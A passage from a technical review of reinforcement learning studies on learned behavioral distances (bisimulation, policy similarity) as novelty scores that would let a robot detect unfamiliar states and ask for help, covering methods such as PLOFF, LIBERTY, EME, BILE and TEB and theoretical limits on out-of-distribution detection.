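| Hopper, hop | 0.3 | 6 | 31 | 195 | 234 |

With this one change, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR without learning a metric at all.

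Researchers often train agents with grayscale videos in the background to show that a method ignores distractions. The study also casts doubt on this test, because the videos were hardly more difficult than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP. Random pixels were the hardest background.

### How well the encoders filter noise

Luo and colleagues also measured the embeddings directly. They took an observation and replaced its noise, leaving the robot's true state unchanged, and recorded the average distance between the two embeddings. Call this distance Pos. They also recorded the average distance between randomly chosen observations, Neg. The denoising factor is

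$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}$$

An encoder has a factor of 1 if it ignores noise completely and 0 if new noise changes its output as much as a new state does.

In ordinary training, several losses shape the encoder at once, and each agent collects different data. Luo and colleagues therefore added an isolated setting, in which a SAC agent with its own encoder collected the data while a second encoder learned only from the metric loss and had no influence on the agent. Methods that needed a transition model used a separate one, whose training didn't affect the second encoder.

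In measurements on six tasks, metric losses alone filtered out some noise, but less than self-prediction alone. Layer normalization helped self-prediction a lot and the metric losses only modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the denoising factor, and the metric loss takes about as much computing time as self-prediction.

MICo had a low factor, as expected, because its distance between a state and itself can be positive. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MICo, because Luo and colleagues used Euclidean distances for every encoder, and MICo uses a different distance.

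Approximation error is only part of the explanation. The exact all-action bisimulation metric ignores exogenous noise, but all five methods approximate on-policy distances, which may be affected by it. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even under an optimal policy. Suppose the robot can earn either 1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $1/0.9$ on the next step. At a discount of 0.9, both choices are worth 1. A policy that picks the first with old wallpaper and the second with new wallpaper is optimal, but the on-policy distance between the two states, which differ only in wallpaper, is $1 + 0.9 \times (1/0.9) = 2$.

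Self-prediction has no such target distance. In their summary of the study, Luo and colleagues explain that it only encourages the embedding to keep information about rewards and future embeddings, and that a small embedding may have to drop the rest. An embedding that kept everything would also satisfy the loss, so the loss doesn't guarantee that the embedding will drop the noise.

DeepMDP's embedding distances can still limit differences in value under extra conditions. Suppose the predictions are perfect, and that for every action, two embeddings one unit apart differ by at most $K_R$ in reward and lead to next embeddings at most $K_P$ apart. If $\gamma K_P < 1$, adding up the discounted reward differences gives

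$$d(s,x) \le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(x)\|$$

where $d$ is the all-action bisimulation metric. With $K_R = 0.1$, $K_P = 1$ and a discount of 0.99, embeddings 0.3 apart belong to states whose optimal values differ by at most 3. Ordinary training doesn't keep $K_R$ and $K_P$ small, so designers would have to enforce these limits separately.

These results are a reason to try a normalized self-predictive encoder before a metric loss when building a novelty score, but they don't rule out better metric losses. Luo and colleagues tested simulated movement tasks with one base algorithm and left out the curiosity reward and action prediction that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added. Their five methods also didn't include the revised metric that Zhang and colleagues proposed the same year.

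### From noise filtering to novelty scores

The denoising factor gives some idea of how often a novelty score would raise false alarms. Rearranging the formula gives $\text{Pos}/\text{Neg} = (1-\text{DF})/(1+\text{DF})$. At a factor of 0.8, changing only the noise moves an embedding by a ninth of the average distance between two random observations. If ice moves the embedding less than new wallpaper does, a threshold low enough to detect the ice will also flag the wallpaper.

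A high denoising factor is much weaker evidence about whether an encoder misses hazards. An encoder that represents only the robot's position has a Pos of zero and a positive Neg, so its denoising factor is a perfect 1, even though it puts icy and dry floors at the same point. The factor also doesn't change if every distance is multiplied by ten, so we can't use it to check whether the distances bound differences in value.

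Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure that also penalizes some mergers of different states. Their encoder groups images by approximate bisimulation distances. For each image, the researchers took the robot's true physical state from the simulator, then compared how much these states varied between groups and within them. As training continued with several distractions in the background, the groups increasingly matched the physical states, while an earlier clustering method that didn't use rewards hardly improved. The new method also used a different loss for its transition model, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the bisimulation distance. A measure based on total variation can still miss a rare difference such as ice, much as a pixel distance does.

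Neither study tested whether a distance can detect unfamiliar states. Luo and colleagues measured returns and noise filtering, and computed the denoising factor from observations of states that the agent's own policy visited. They also tested agents on backgrounds that were absent from training, and all the methods had trouble with new photographs when each agent had trained with a single photograph as its background. The methods did better with video backgrounds, probably because a changing background gives the encoder more to learn from. A robot trained with only one background may therefore still raise a false alarm when the background changes, even if it uses a behavioral distance.

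## How have these distances performed as novelty scores in experiments?

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing a nearest-neighbor score with a bisimulation-style distance. It studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try out actions themselves. These agents tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, because no experience corrects their estimates. The paper's method, PLOFF, therefore gives an action less credit the farther it is from the nearest recorded one.

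### A penalty for unfamiliar actions

PLOFF measures the distance between two pairs of a state and an action:

$$d(s,a;\,x,b) = |R(s,a)-R(x,b)| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[d(s',a';\,x',a')\big]$$

Here $a'$ is a uniformly random action, the same in both next states. Two pairs are close if their immediate rewards are similar and if taking the same random actions afterward would also lead to similar rewards.

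The equation doesn't include a policy, so the distance doesn't become outdated as the agent learns. It also reflects dangers that the agent avoids. Suppose the warehouse robot can make two forward moves, one into each junction from the earlier example, where turning right earns 1 at $s$ and −10 at $t$. The distance between these moves is $0.9 \times (0+11)/2 = 4.95$, even if the robot always turns left. However, the distance bounds differences in value only for a robot that acts at random after its first action.

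A network learns the distance from the dataset. If $N(s,a)$ is the distance from $(s,a)$ to the nearest recorded pair, the agent receives a bonus proportional to

$$Q(s,a)\,e^{-\beta N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the action. A recorded action gets the full bonus. With $\beta = 0.5$, an action at distance 2 gets 37% of it.

PLOFF finds the nearest neighbors of each recorded state in advance and searches only among those, because searching up to two million transitions at every update would be slow. Every state it looks up during training comes from the dataset, and only the actions are new. The experiments therefore test how well the distance handles unfamiliar actions in familiar states, which is easier than handling unfamiliar states.

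Dadashi and colleagues prove that the sampled version of the distance converges if transitions are deterministic and every combination of two state-action pairs has at least some fixed, nonzero probability of appearing in a sample. But if the second condition holds, the data eventually contain every state-action pair, and every novelty score is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the situations in which an agent would need the score.

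### Learned distance against plain distance

Dadashi and colleagues tested PLOFF on simulated walking robots and a simulated hand, with 12 datasets for each. They also tried the same penalty with the Euclidean distance between raw state-action measurements. The table shows average scores on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert gets about 100. The spreads are standard deviations over ten seeds, averaged over the datasets.

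| Penalty | Locomotion | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance | 48.0 ± 5.4 | 45.0 ± 5.7 |
| Euclidean distance | 47.0 ± 5.7 | 43.2 ± 4.3 |
| None | 7.3 ± 3.0 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |

Staying close to the data affected scores far more than the choice of distance did. The learned distance led the Euclidean distance by only 1.0 and 1.8 points, well within the spreads. Its lead in hand manipulation comes from a single dataset, in which an expert moves a ball to a target. On that dataset, the learned distance scored 107.0 and the Euclidean distance 77.3. On the other 11 datasets, the Euclidean distance averaged slightly higher, at about 40.0 compared with 39.4.

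This may be because the agents received short lists of physical measurements. Dadashi and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance already works well on some tasks of this kind. They expect it to do poorly on camera images, where differences in wallpaper could dominate the distance, but they didn't test images.

The penalty can also hurt performance, because an agent that stays close to bad data learns bad behavior. With data from a randomly acting HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, PLOFF scored 1.7, while the same algorithm without a penalty scored 28.0.

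Dadashi and colleagues also ran two smaller checks on the distance itself. In the first, they added random noise to recorded states or actions, and the distance from the originals grew with the amount of noise. This is reassuring, but a Euclidean distance would pass the same check. In the second, they trained the distance in a grid world with walls and a single rewarded cell. It followed the layout of the walls fairly well near the reward but tended to merge states far from it, as on the warehouse robot's delivery loop.

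### Distance from the starting state

Most other experiments with learned behavioral distances concern exploration bonuses. These experiments are good evidence about novelty scores if the bonus compares the current state with the states in memory, as *Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance* does using temporal distance. The main bonuses based on bisimulation don't make this comparison.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric*, introduced LIBERTY. Its distance adds a third term to the on-policy bisimulation metric, namely the difference between an inverse dynamics model's outputs for the two states. An accurate inverse model outputs the action the agent took, so this term mostly measures whether the actions differed, much as the policy similarity metric does. For a step from $s_t$ to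 $s_{t+1}$, the bonus is

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, s_0) - d(s_t, s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the episode began. At a discount of 0.9, moving from a place at distance 2 to one at distance 5 earns 2.5. It earns the same on the hundredth visit as on the first, unless the learned distance has changed in the meantime. Going back costs 3.2.

The bonus is a form of potential-based reward shaping, in which the bonuses along a route nearly cancel out. After $T$ steps their discounted total is $\gamma^T d(s_T, s_0)$, whatever route the agent took to $s_T$. This form of shaping never changes which policy is optimal, which helps when learning a task. But the bonus doesn't depend on which places the agent has already recorded.

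Wang and colleagues tested LIBERTY on six simulated robots that received their accumulated reward only once every 10 or 40 steps. It had the highest score in 9 of the 12 cases. The strongest competitor was usually RIDE, a bonus based on the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of consecutive states. When LIBERTY used only the bisimulation metric, without the inverse dynamics term, it scored below RIDE in 10 of the 12 cases. On HalfCheetah with a delay of 10 steps, for example, LIBERTY scored 2973, RIDE 2467 and the bisimulation-only version 1783.

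In another test, the agents trained on HalfCheetah with the bonus alone. The researchers divided the state space into 100 bins and counted how many each agent reached. LIBERTY reached about 72% of the bins and RIDE about 69%.

### Distance from the previous state

A year later, *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared LIBERTY with RIDE and NovelD in harder environments: Robosuite, which simulates robot arms; MiniGrid, the grid worlds described earlier; and Habitat, which simulates the interiors of real buildings in photographic detail. RIDE and NovelD normally also count visits within the episode. RIDE divides its bonus by the square root of the count, and NovelD gives a bonus only on the first visit. The table gives average success rates.

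| Method | Robosuite | MiniGrid | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERTY | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| NovelD | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| NovelD without visit counts | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RIDE | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| RIDE without visit counts | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RIDE and NovelD need visit counts, which act as a simple memory. Without them, neither method reached the goal in MiniGrid or Habitat. A large change from one step to the next is evidently a poor substitute for a record of where the agent has been. However, LIBERTY's result of 0.73 shows that an agent can sometimes explore well without such a memory.

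The MiniGrid column, where LIBERTY scores 0.00, matches the paper's separate results for only one MiniGrid task, a corridor where the agent must find a key. LIBERTY scored 0.12 in a chain of rooms and 0.93 in a maze with blocked doors. The failures are still serious, and Yiming Wang is the first author of both papers, so they don't come from a competing lab.

The new method in the 2024 paper, EME, starts from a distance similar to MICo and adds a measure of how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two states. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the order of the states, so the distance isn't symmetric. It is also infinite if the policy never takes an action in one state that it does take in the other. The bonus is

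$$d(s_t, s_{t+1}) \times \min\{\max\{\zeta, 1\}, 10\}$$

where $\zeta$ is the variance among the predictions of several reward models, six by default. The models tend to agree where they have had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. $\zeta$ is therefore the part of the bonus that depends most directly on what the agent has recorded.

When Wang and colleagues fixed this factor at 1, leaving only the distance, performance fell significantly. The distance also contributed, since EME still did best on Atari video games after the researchers gave RIDE and LIBERTY the same factor.

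The factor depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the predictions lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so the factor stays at 1 however little the models have learned. It can rise only if the rewards are larger or some models predict values far outside the range of the rewards.

EME also uses the variance among the models' predictions to correct the reward term of its distance, with the same identity as RAP. However, the identity requires the variance of the reward over the policy's actions. At the junction with rewards of 11 and −9, that variance is 100, but six models that have learned both rewards perfectly make identical predictions, so the correction is zero. EME therefore still has this approximation gap, although Wang and colleagues present it as free of the gap in earlier methods.

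In MiniGrid, EME scored between 0.65 and 0.95 on all six tasks, including three in which some blocks changed color at every step. RIDE, which uses visit counts, scored nearly as high on most of the tasks. In simulated robot tasks with delayed rewards, EME and LIBERTY each scored higher in about half of 18 cases.

In one ablation, Wang and colleagues computed EME's distance on embeddings from an inverse dynamics model and from a bisimulation-based encoder. Performance fell in both cases because the embeddings became so compact that all states looked similar and the bonus soon dropped to nearly zero. For an alarm, a small distance between consecutive moments often helps by avoiding false alarms. But the result doesn't show whether the encoders dropped only irrelevant details or also some that matter.

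BILE, from 2025, also compares consecutive states. At the start of each episode, it draws a random vector $z$ and tells the policy what it is. Each step then earns

$$\big(\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big) \cdot z$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. Without discounting, these bonuses add up to $(\phi(s_0)-\phi(s_T))\cdot z$, so the agent earns most by ending the episode far from the start in the direction that $z$ selects. Different vectors send it to different places. In one of the simulated buildings, Wang and colleagues plotted an agent's paths under several vectors, and together they reached all the rooms.

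BILE explored more of the Habitat buildings than EME, LIBERTY or RIDE and did best on the robot-arm and MiniGrid tasks, with three to five runs per task. This is good evidence that the embedding helps an agent spread out. It doesn't show that the distance can identify new states, because BILE gives the same reward for following a familiar corridor as a new one if both lie in the right direction.

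### Distance from an average

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, introduced TEB, which comes closer to using a memory. At each update it draws a batch of recorded transitions and averages their rewards and their predicted next embeddings. The result serves as an anchor. TEB measures each state's distance to the anchor and, like LIBERTY, pays the agent for increasing it:

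$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, s_\star) - d(s_t, s_\star)$$

The anchor $s_\star$ moves as the data change, so the bonus responds to experience. But the average of the data can be far from every state in it. Suppose the robot has spent equal time at the two ends of a corridor, at 0 and 10 meters, and the distance between states is their difference in position. The anchor is then at 5 meters. When the robot first visits the middle of the corridor, its distance to the anchor is 0, while both familiar ends are 5 away. A nearest-neighbor score gives the opposite ranking, with 5 for the middle and 0 for the ends.

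Liang and colleagues found that the average made a better anchor than the starting state or a random recorded state. On six robot-arm tasks with camera images and sparse rewards, TEB beat the best of six other methods five times:

| Task | TEB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out of hole | 93.1% | 76.1% |
| Pick and place | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Push back | 98.4% | 65.0% |
| Close box | 96.8% | 97.3% |
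| Pull with stick | 87.8% | 71.5% |
| Push coffee mug | 91.7% | 87.0% |

The success rates are the best reached during training, averaged over three seeds. Liang and colleagues adjusted the bonus weight for some tasks, from 0.05 for pulling with the stick to 10 for pushing back.

TEB covered the most ground in each of seven mazes without rewards. In one of the square mazes, it reached 87% of the area, compared with 71% for the next-best method. These results are evidence for plain geometric distance rather than for the bisimulation metric, because the agent's input was just its two coordinates and Liang and colleagues didn't train an embedding. With no rewards to predict, the distance to the anchor was mostly the distance between the agent's predicted next position and the average one.

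The table below summarizes what each method compares the current state with.

| Method | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| PLOFF | Nearest recorded state-action pair |
| LIBERTY | Starting state of the episode |
| EME | Previous state |
| BILE | Previous state, in a random direction |
| TEB | Average of a batch of recorded transitions |

Only PLOFF computes a novelty score as defined here, and it does so for actions. The other methods' successes show that a behavioral distance can guide an agent toward useful experience, but a robot can't use their bonuses to tell whether its data support the action it is about to take.

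Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependency-Aware Trajectory-Level Behavioural Metric for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison from single steps to whole trajectories. Their method identifies the states that contribute most to a trajectory and estimates the trajectory's return. They report better exploration than earlier methods in environments that change from one episode to the next. Comparing whole trajectories could help recognize an unusual trip, but a robot deciding whether to ask for help needs a score before the trip ends.

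### Do the repairs for sparse rewards measure behavior?

When rewards are rare, bisimulation distances shrink and the encoder may collapse. TEB and BILE both prevent this by adding another distance to the reward difference. A novelty score based on the result depends on what that added distance measures.

TEB replaces the true rewards with random draws from a reward predictor, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Even where every reward is zero, two independent draws usually differ. If the mean is zero and $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, the average absolute difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\sigma$. Liang and colleagues use this to prove that the average distance between states in a region without rewards stays above zero.

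But the noise adds the same amount to every pair of states. If the agent stays within the region, the only solution of the metric's equation is

$$d(s,x) = \frac{1.13\,\sigma}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } x$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the discount of 0.97 that TEB used for the robot-arm tasks, every state is about 3.8 away from every state, including itself. An icy floor and a dry one are therefore exactly as far apart as the same wall before and after a change of wallpaper. The distances carry no information about behavior, even though they have not collapsed.

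No encoder can reproduce such distances exactly. An embedding is always at distance zero from itself, and a Euclidean space with 50 dimensions, the size of TEB's embedding, can hold at most 51 points that are all equally far apart. The network therefore has to place some states farther apart than others, and the noise does not favor the differences that matter. The network may well separate states by how they look, which a behavioral distance was supposed to avoid.

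The separation also depends on how uncertain the predictor remains. TEB allows $\sigma$ to fall as low as 0.0001, where the common distance is only about 0.004.

Once the agent has found some rewards, TEB's predictor can provide information about behavior. Its training targets are sums of rewards over several steps, so the predicted mean also rises in states shortly before a reward. The network may then extend the prediction to similar states. On most of the three tasks tested, agents trained with predicted rewards learned better than agents trained with true rewards, even without the exploration bonus. This could be because the predictions contain information about upcoming rewards or only because they prevent collapse, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

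BILE's added term consists of prediction errors. If $e(s)$ is the error in predicting what follows state $s$, the term for states $s$ and $x$ is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(e(s) + e(x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets its weight. Wang and colleagues add the two errors instead of taking their difference. Two states that the model predicts equally badly are therefore far apart, even if they are identical. If all rewards are zero and the error is $e$ everywhere, every distance equals $\alpha e/(1-\gamma)$, including that from a state to itself. With $\alpha = 1$, $e = 0.1$ and a discount of 0.99, this comes to 10.

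When the prediction errors vary, two states that both lead to surprising outcomes are farther apart than two that both lead to predictable ones. This could be useful to a cautious robot, because prediction errors are often large where data are scarce. But the robot could use the prediction error directly. And because the errors shrink with training, the distances between states in a part of the building without rewards can still collapse later.

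Zhu and colleagues deal with collapse by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the representations diverse. This can preserve distinctions between trajectories, but those distinctions may not concern behavior.

### Detectors of unfamiliar states

A separate line of research tries to detect unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, which is much closer to what a novelty score is for. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) divides the changes an agent may face into two groups. Sensory anomalies, such as a smudge on the camera, affect only what the agent observes. Semantic anomalies, such as a change in gravity, affect how the world responds to the agent's actions.

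An early detector in the review measures how uncertain the agent is about its action. Two newer ones use world models, which learn from experience in training to predict future states. RIQN predicts several steps ahead from the states so far. PEDM uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Both raise an alarm when the prediction is wrong. Earlier benchmarks tested such detectors with changed gravity, altered speeds or fresh random noise at every step.

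Nasvytis and colleagues object that real faults tend to persist. They therefore built test environments in which the noise at each step depends on earlier noise, for example

$$Y_t = 0.95\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance. In some environments the noise distorts the observations, and in others it changes the state itself. The existing detectors failed to identify these anomalies. A new detector, DEXTER, did so reliably. It computes many statistics of the recent observations, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, and passes them to a standard anomaly detector. A variant that adds up the evidence over time needed fewer steps to raise an alarm.

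These detectors use action uncertainty, prediction error or time-series statistics. None measures a bisimulation, policy similarity or control-based distance to recorded states, and no published benchmark appears to compare such a distance with them.

The existing benchmarks would also be poorly suited to evaluating a behavioral distance. Researchers usually count an alarm as correct whenever they have changed the environment, whether or not the change matters. An exact bisimulation metric that ignored harmless sensor noise would have an AUROC near 0.5 on that noise and look like a failed detector. To evaluate it fairly, researchers would have to separate the changes that make the agent's decisions worse from those that don't, as Farid and colleagues did with their drone.

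A distance on single camera images can't detect a change in dynamics that doesn't show in the image, such as ice that looks just like a dry floor. A world-model detector can detect that the robot slid farther than predicted when it braked. This warning comes only after the robot has braked, so it may be too late for the first patch of ice but in time for the second. The two kinds of score could complement each other, since a distance can flag a visibly strange floor before the robot drives onto it.

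### Asking for help

There also appears to be no published experiment that uses a bisimulation metric, a policy similarity metric or a control-based distance to decide when an agent asks for help. The nearest evidence is indirect, because Trinh and colleagues' agents asked an expert for help using an anomaly detector based on ordinary policy features, and Plaut and colleagues' theorems assume exact distances.

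Researchers could test this directly without new theory. They could train several encoders on the same recordings, set each threshold so that the robot asks equally often, and then introduce changes it hasn't encountered, some harmless and some dangerous. They would count how often the robot asks about new wallpaper and how often it drives onto ice without asking. The comparison should include asking at random and using plain Euclidean distance, since PLOFF's learned distance barely improved on Euclidean distance.

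## Can a distance learned from limited data recognize what the data lack?

An experiment of this kind would also show how much the encoders are affected by a problem common to all learned behavioral distances. The exact distance from a new state depends on the rewards and transitions there, which the agent hasn't observed and has to predict. The agent then uses those predictions to compute a novelty score that is supposed to show where they lack support.

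### A goal or a pit

Suppose the warehouse has a north corridor and a south corridor, both divided into sections 1 meter long. The robot has driven to the end of the north corridor, where driving forward delivers a parcel and earns 10. In the south corridor, it has always braked one section before the end. Braking in either corridor earns 0 and ends the trip. The south corridor ends at a dark doorway. Driving through the doorway also ends the trip, and it earns 10 if a delivery point is behind it (the goal world) or −50 if an open pit is behind it (the pit world).

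The robot has never reached the doorway, so its recordings are the same in both worlds, and a learning algorithm computes the same distance from them. The true bisimulation distance between the ends of the two corridors is 0 in the goal world and 60 in the pit world. If the algorithm computes 0, the robot misses the pit. If it computes 60, the robot raises a false alarm at the goal, and if it computes 30, the distance is wrong by 30 in both worlds.

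The same argument works for any two environments that would produce the same data but differ at a new state $s$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the exact distances from $s$ to a familiar state in the two environments, and let $\hat d$ be the learned distance. Then

$$|\hat d - d_1| + |\hat d - d_2| \ge |d_1 - d_2|$$

so in at least one environment the error is at least half the difference between $d_1$ and $d_2$. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the same limit applies to its average error. More recordings of the same kind don't help. Making the pit visible doesn't help either, because there is also a world in which the same picture shows a pit painted on a safe floor.

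A cautious agent doesn't need the exact distance. It could use the largest distance that is possible given its data:

$$\bar d(s,x) = \max_{M \in \mathcal{C}(D)} d_M(s,x)$$

where $\mathcal{C}(D)$ is a set of environments that could have produced the dataset $D$. The robot would then ask for help at the doorway in both worlds, which is reasonable given what it knows. But if $\mathcal{C}(D)$ contains every environment that fits the data, it also contains one in which new wallpaper marks a pit. Every new state then gets the highest possible score, and the robot asks about everything it hasn't recorded. To let the robot ignore new wallpaper, its designers have to exclude some environments that the recordings don't rule out.

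Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a similar result for novelty detection in general. A learner given only familiar inputs can't learn to tell them apart from novel ones without further assumptions, because too many combinations of familiar and novel distributions fit any finite sample. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems too, but point out that some of the conditions behind them may not hold in practice. The table shows which assumptions are enough in Garov and Chaudhuri's analysis. In every row, no input can be both familiar and novel.

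| Further assumption | Does enough data eventually work? | Is there a fixed amount that always suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Familiar and novel inputs are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of familiar inputs, or of novel ones, has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
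| Familiar inputs fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The region is convex and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

When the designers know $\tau$, Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input as familiar only if no possible novel distribution contains it. The method therefore accepts every input within $\tau$ of a stored one, which amounts to thresholding the novelty score at $\tau$. However, the theorem assumes the distance is given. If an encoder trained on dry floors maps icy and dry floors to the same point, the distance between them is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

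### Missing transitions between recorded states

The doorway also affects distances between recorded states. The robot has recorded the next-to-last section of both corridors, but in the southern corridor it has only braked there. The exact distance between these two sections is 0 in the goal world and $0.9 \times 60 = 54$ in the pit world.

Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why bisimulation losses work well for agents that collect their own data but often fail on fixed datasets. Networks learn these distances by reducing the residual, the gap between the two sides of the metric's equation:

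$$\Big|\hat d(s,x) - \big(|r_s-r_x| + \gamma\, \hat d(s',x')\big)\Big|$$

The error in the learned distance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average residual over the pairs of states that the policy would encounter, but training can only reduce the residual on recorded pairs. Suppose two states have zero reward and an exact distance of 0, and the data contain nothing about what happens after their next states. If a network puts the two states 9 apart and their next states 10 apart, the residual for the first pair is zero at a discount of 0.9, since $9 = 0.9 \times 10$, even though the learned distance is wrong by 9.

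In the corridors, the learned distance can instead be too small. A network that predicts a delivery point behind the doorway can put the two next-to-last sections at distance 0 from each other. This fits every recording, but in the pit world the correct distance is 54. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a learned distance will reveal hazards.

Zang and colleagues also measured the gap on data from a simulated robot. With between 100 and 2,000 transitions, the average squared residual was at most 0.0032, while the average squared error was about 0.28 to 0.29. The error figure is less certain because they used the difference in value between two states in place of the exact distance. They argue that this difference should equal the distance in a deterministic environment, but states $x$ and $u$ in the earlier example had the same value and were 2 apart.

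### Learning only from recorded actions

Zang and colleagues propose two remedies. One changes the training loss. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the target distance minus the current estimate, the network minimizes the average of

$$\tau\,\max(\hat\epsilon,0)^2 + (1-\tau)\,\max(-\hat\epsilon,0)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the gap in Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem. At $\tau = 0.5$, the network learns the ordinary average of its targets. A higher $\tau$ penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If the target is 0 half the time and 10 half the time, the best estimate, called an expectile, is $10\tau$. Zang and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with a fixed dataset, as $\tau$ approaches 1, the distance approaches the largest value that any recorded actions give.

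Relying on recorded actions keeps invented distances to unrecorded states from distorting the other distances. But no recorded action leads through the doorway, so the pit doesn't affect the result at any $\tau$. The loss can also make familiar states look novel. At the junction where turning left earns 11 and turning right earns −9, two random turns differ in reward by 0 or 20 with equal probability. The junction's distance to itself is therefore 10 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 14 at $\tau = 0.7$, and it approaches 20 as $\tau$ approaches 1.

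The other remedy is for encoders with a limited range of distances, such as SimSR. Zang and colleagues rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply reward differences by $1-\gamma$, the weight that Ferns and colleagues suggested for exact metrics. No exact distance can then exceed 1, so the cosine distance can represent the whole range. SimSR failed on almost all 12 datasets from simulated walking robots without this scaling. Adding the scaling made it perform about as well as the same learning algorithm without a pretrained encoder, and adding the new loss improved the results further. Among values of $\tau$ from 0.3 to 0.7, 0.6 worked best, and performance dropped sharply at 0.7.

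On eight datasets of camera images, the two changes together raised SimSR's total return from 3,507 to 4,099. (4,099 is the sum of the individual scores, but the paper prints 4,043.) The best of four other pretraining methods reached 3,571. The new loss alone raised MICo's total from 2,715 to 3,247, and about half of that gain came from one dataset. These averages over three seeds are good evidence that the remedies help an agent learn a task from fixed data. Zang and colleagues didn't test whether the distances can be used to detect states outside the data.

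### New inputs that look familiar to the encoder

Even if the recordings contained every transition between familiar states, the encoder would still have to embed images it had never received, and training determines its output only for recorded images. Suppose the robot has driven on ramps of up to 5 degrees, and the encoder represents the slope with a number that stops rising at 5. A ramp of 20 degrees then gets the same embedding as one of 5 degrees, although slope mattered in training. The networks that predict rewards and next states receive only the embedding, so they can't distinguish the two ramps either.

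Common safeguards against representation collapse only keep recorded states apart from one another. An encoder can therefore spread out its training images and still give a new image the same representation as one of them.

### Features that never varied

Training may also fail to make the encoder represent a feature at all. If the floor was dry in every recording, encoding its dryness can't help a network predict the next reward, state or action, and any pressure toward small embeddings favors leaving it out. The encoder learns to ignore grip, and nothing in the recordings corrects this.

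In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the coin was always at the far right in training. They found no correlation between the coin's appearance in the middle of a level and requests for help from the detector that used the agent's features. A detector that used raw images barely did better than the methods based on action uncertainty. They suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out from the background, the ground and the monsters.

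*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a subtler case. An agent had to visit several places in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. After training, the researchers paired it with partners that moved at random or chose the worst possible order. The partner's reliability hadn't varied in training, so the training data would have given a learned distance no basis for separating good partners from bad ones. The agent received its latest reward as an input, but this gave it evidence of a mistake only after it had made one.

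*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a general version of this problem for features learned without labels. A detector based on these features fails if the information needed for the training task is independent of the information that defines the labels. The paper concludes that no such detector can work for every set of labels, because some labels will always be independent of what the network learned. For the robot, "safe to brake" could be one of those labels.

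### What estimates from samples can guarantee

Tao and colleagues' metric can compare states in different environments, and it precisely measures what the recordings don't determine. For example, the doorway in the goal world is at distance 60 from the same doorway in the pit world. The optimal values of two states in different environments also differ by at most the distance between them.

The metric obeys a triangle inequality across environments, which Tao and colleagues use to limit the error of an estimated metric. Let $M$ be the real environment and $\hat M$ the one reconstructed from samples. For every pair of states,

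$$|d_M(s,x) - d_{\hat M}(s,x)| \le 2\max_y\, d\big((y,M),(y,\hat M)\big)$$

The right side compares every state $y$ with its own reconstruction. If the rewards are known, it is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma \bar R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{y,a}\,\text{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid y,a),\,\hat P(\cdot \mid y,a)\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is again the largest difference in reward between two states under the same action. With $\bar R = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, the factor in front is 180. If the robot has never tried some action in some state, the total variation distance there could be 1. The limit on the error is then 180, although no distance can be larger than 10. A single untried action makes the guarantee useless for every pair of states, because the bound takes the maximum over all of them.

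The theorem avoids this by assuming the same number of samples for every action in every state. It also assumes the rewards are known, but the robot doesn't know the reward behind the doorway. PLOFF's convergence theorem has a similar coverage condition, and Dadashi and colleagues warn that with limited coverage the learned distance may merge state-action pairs that should be separate.

### What each remedy assumes

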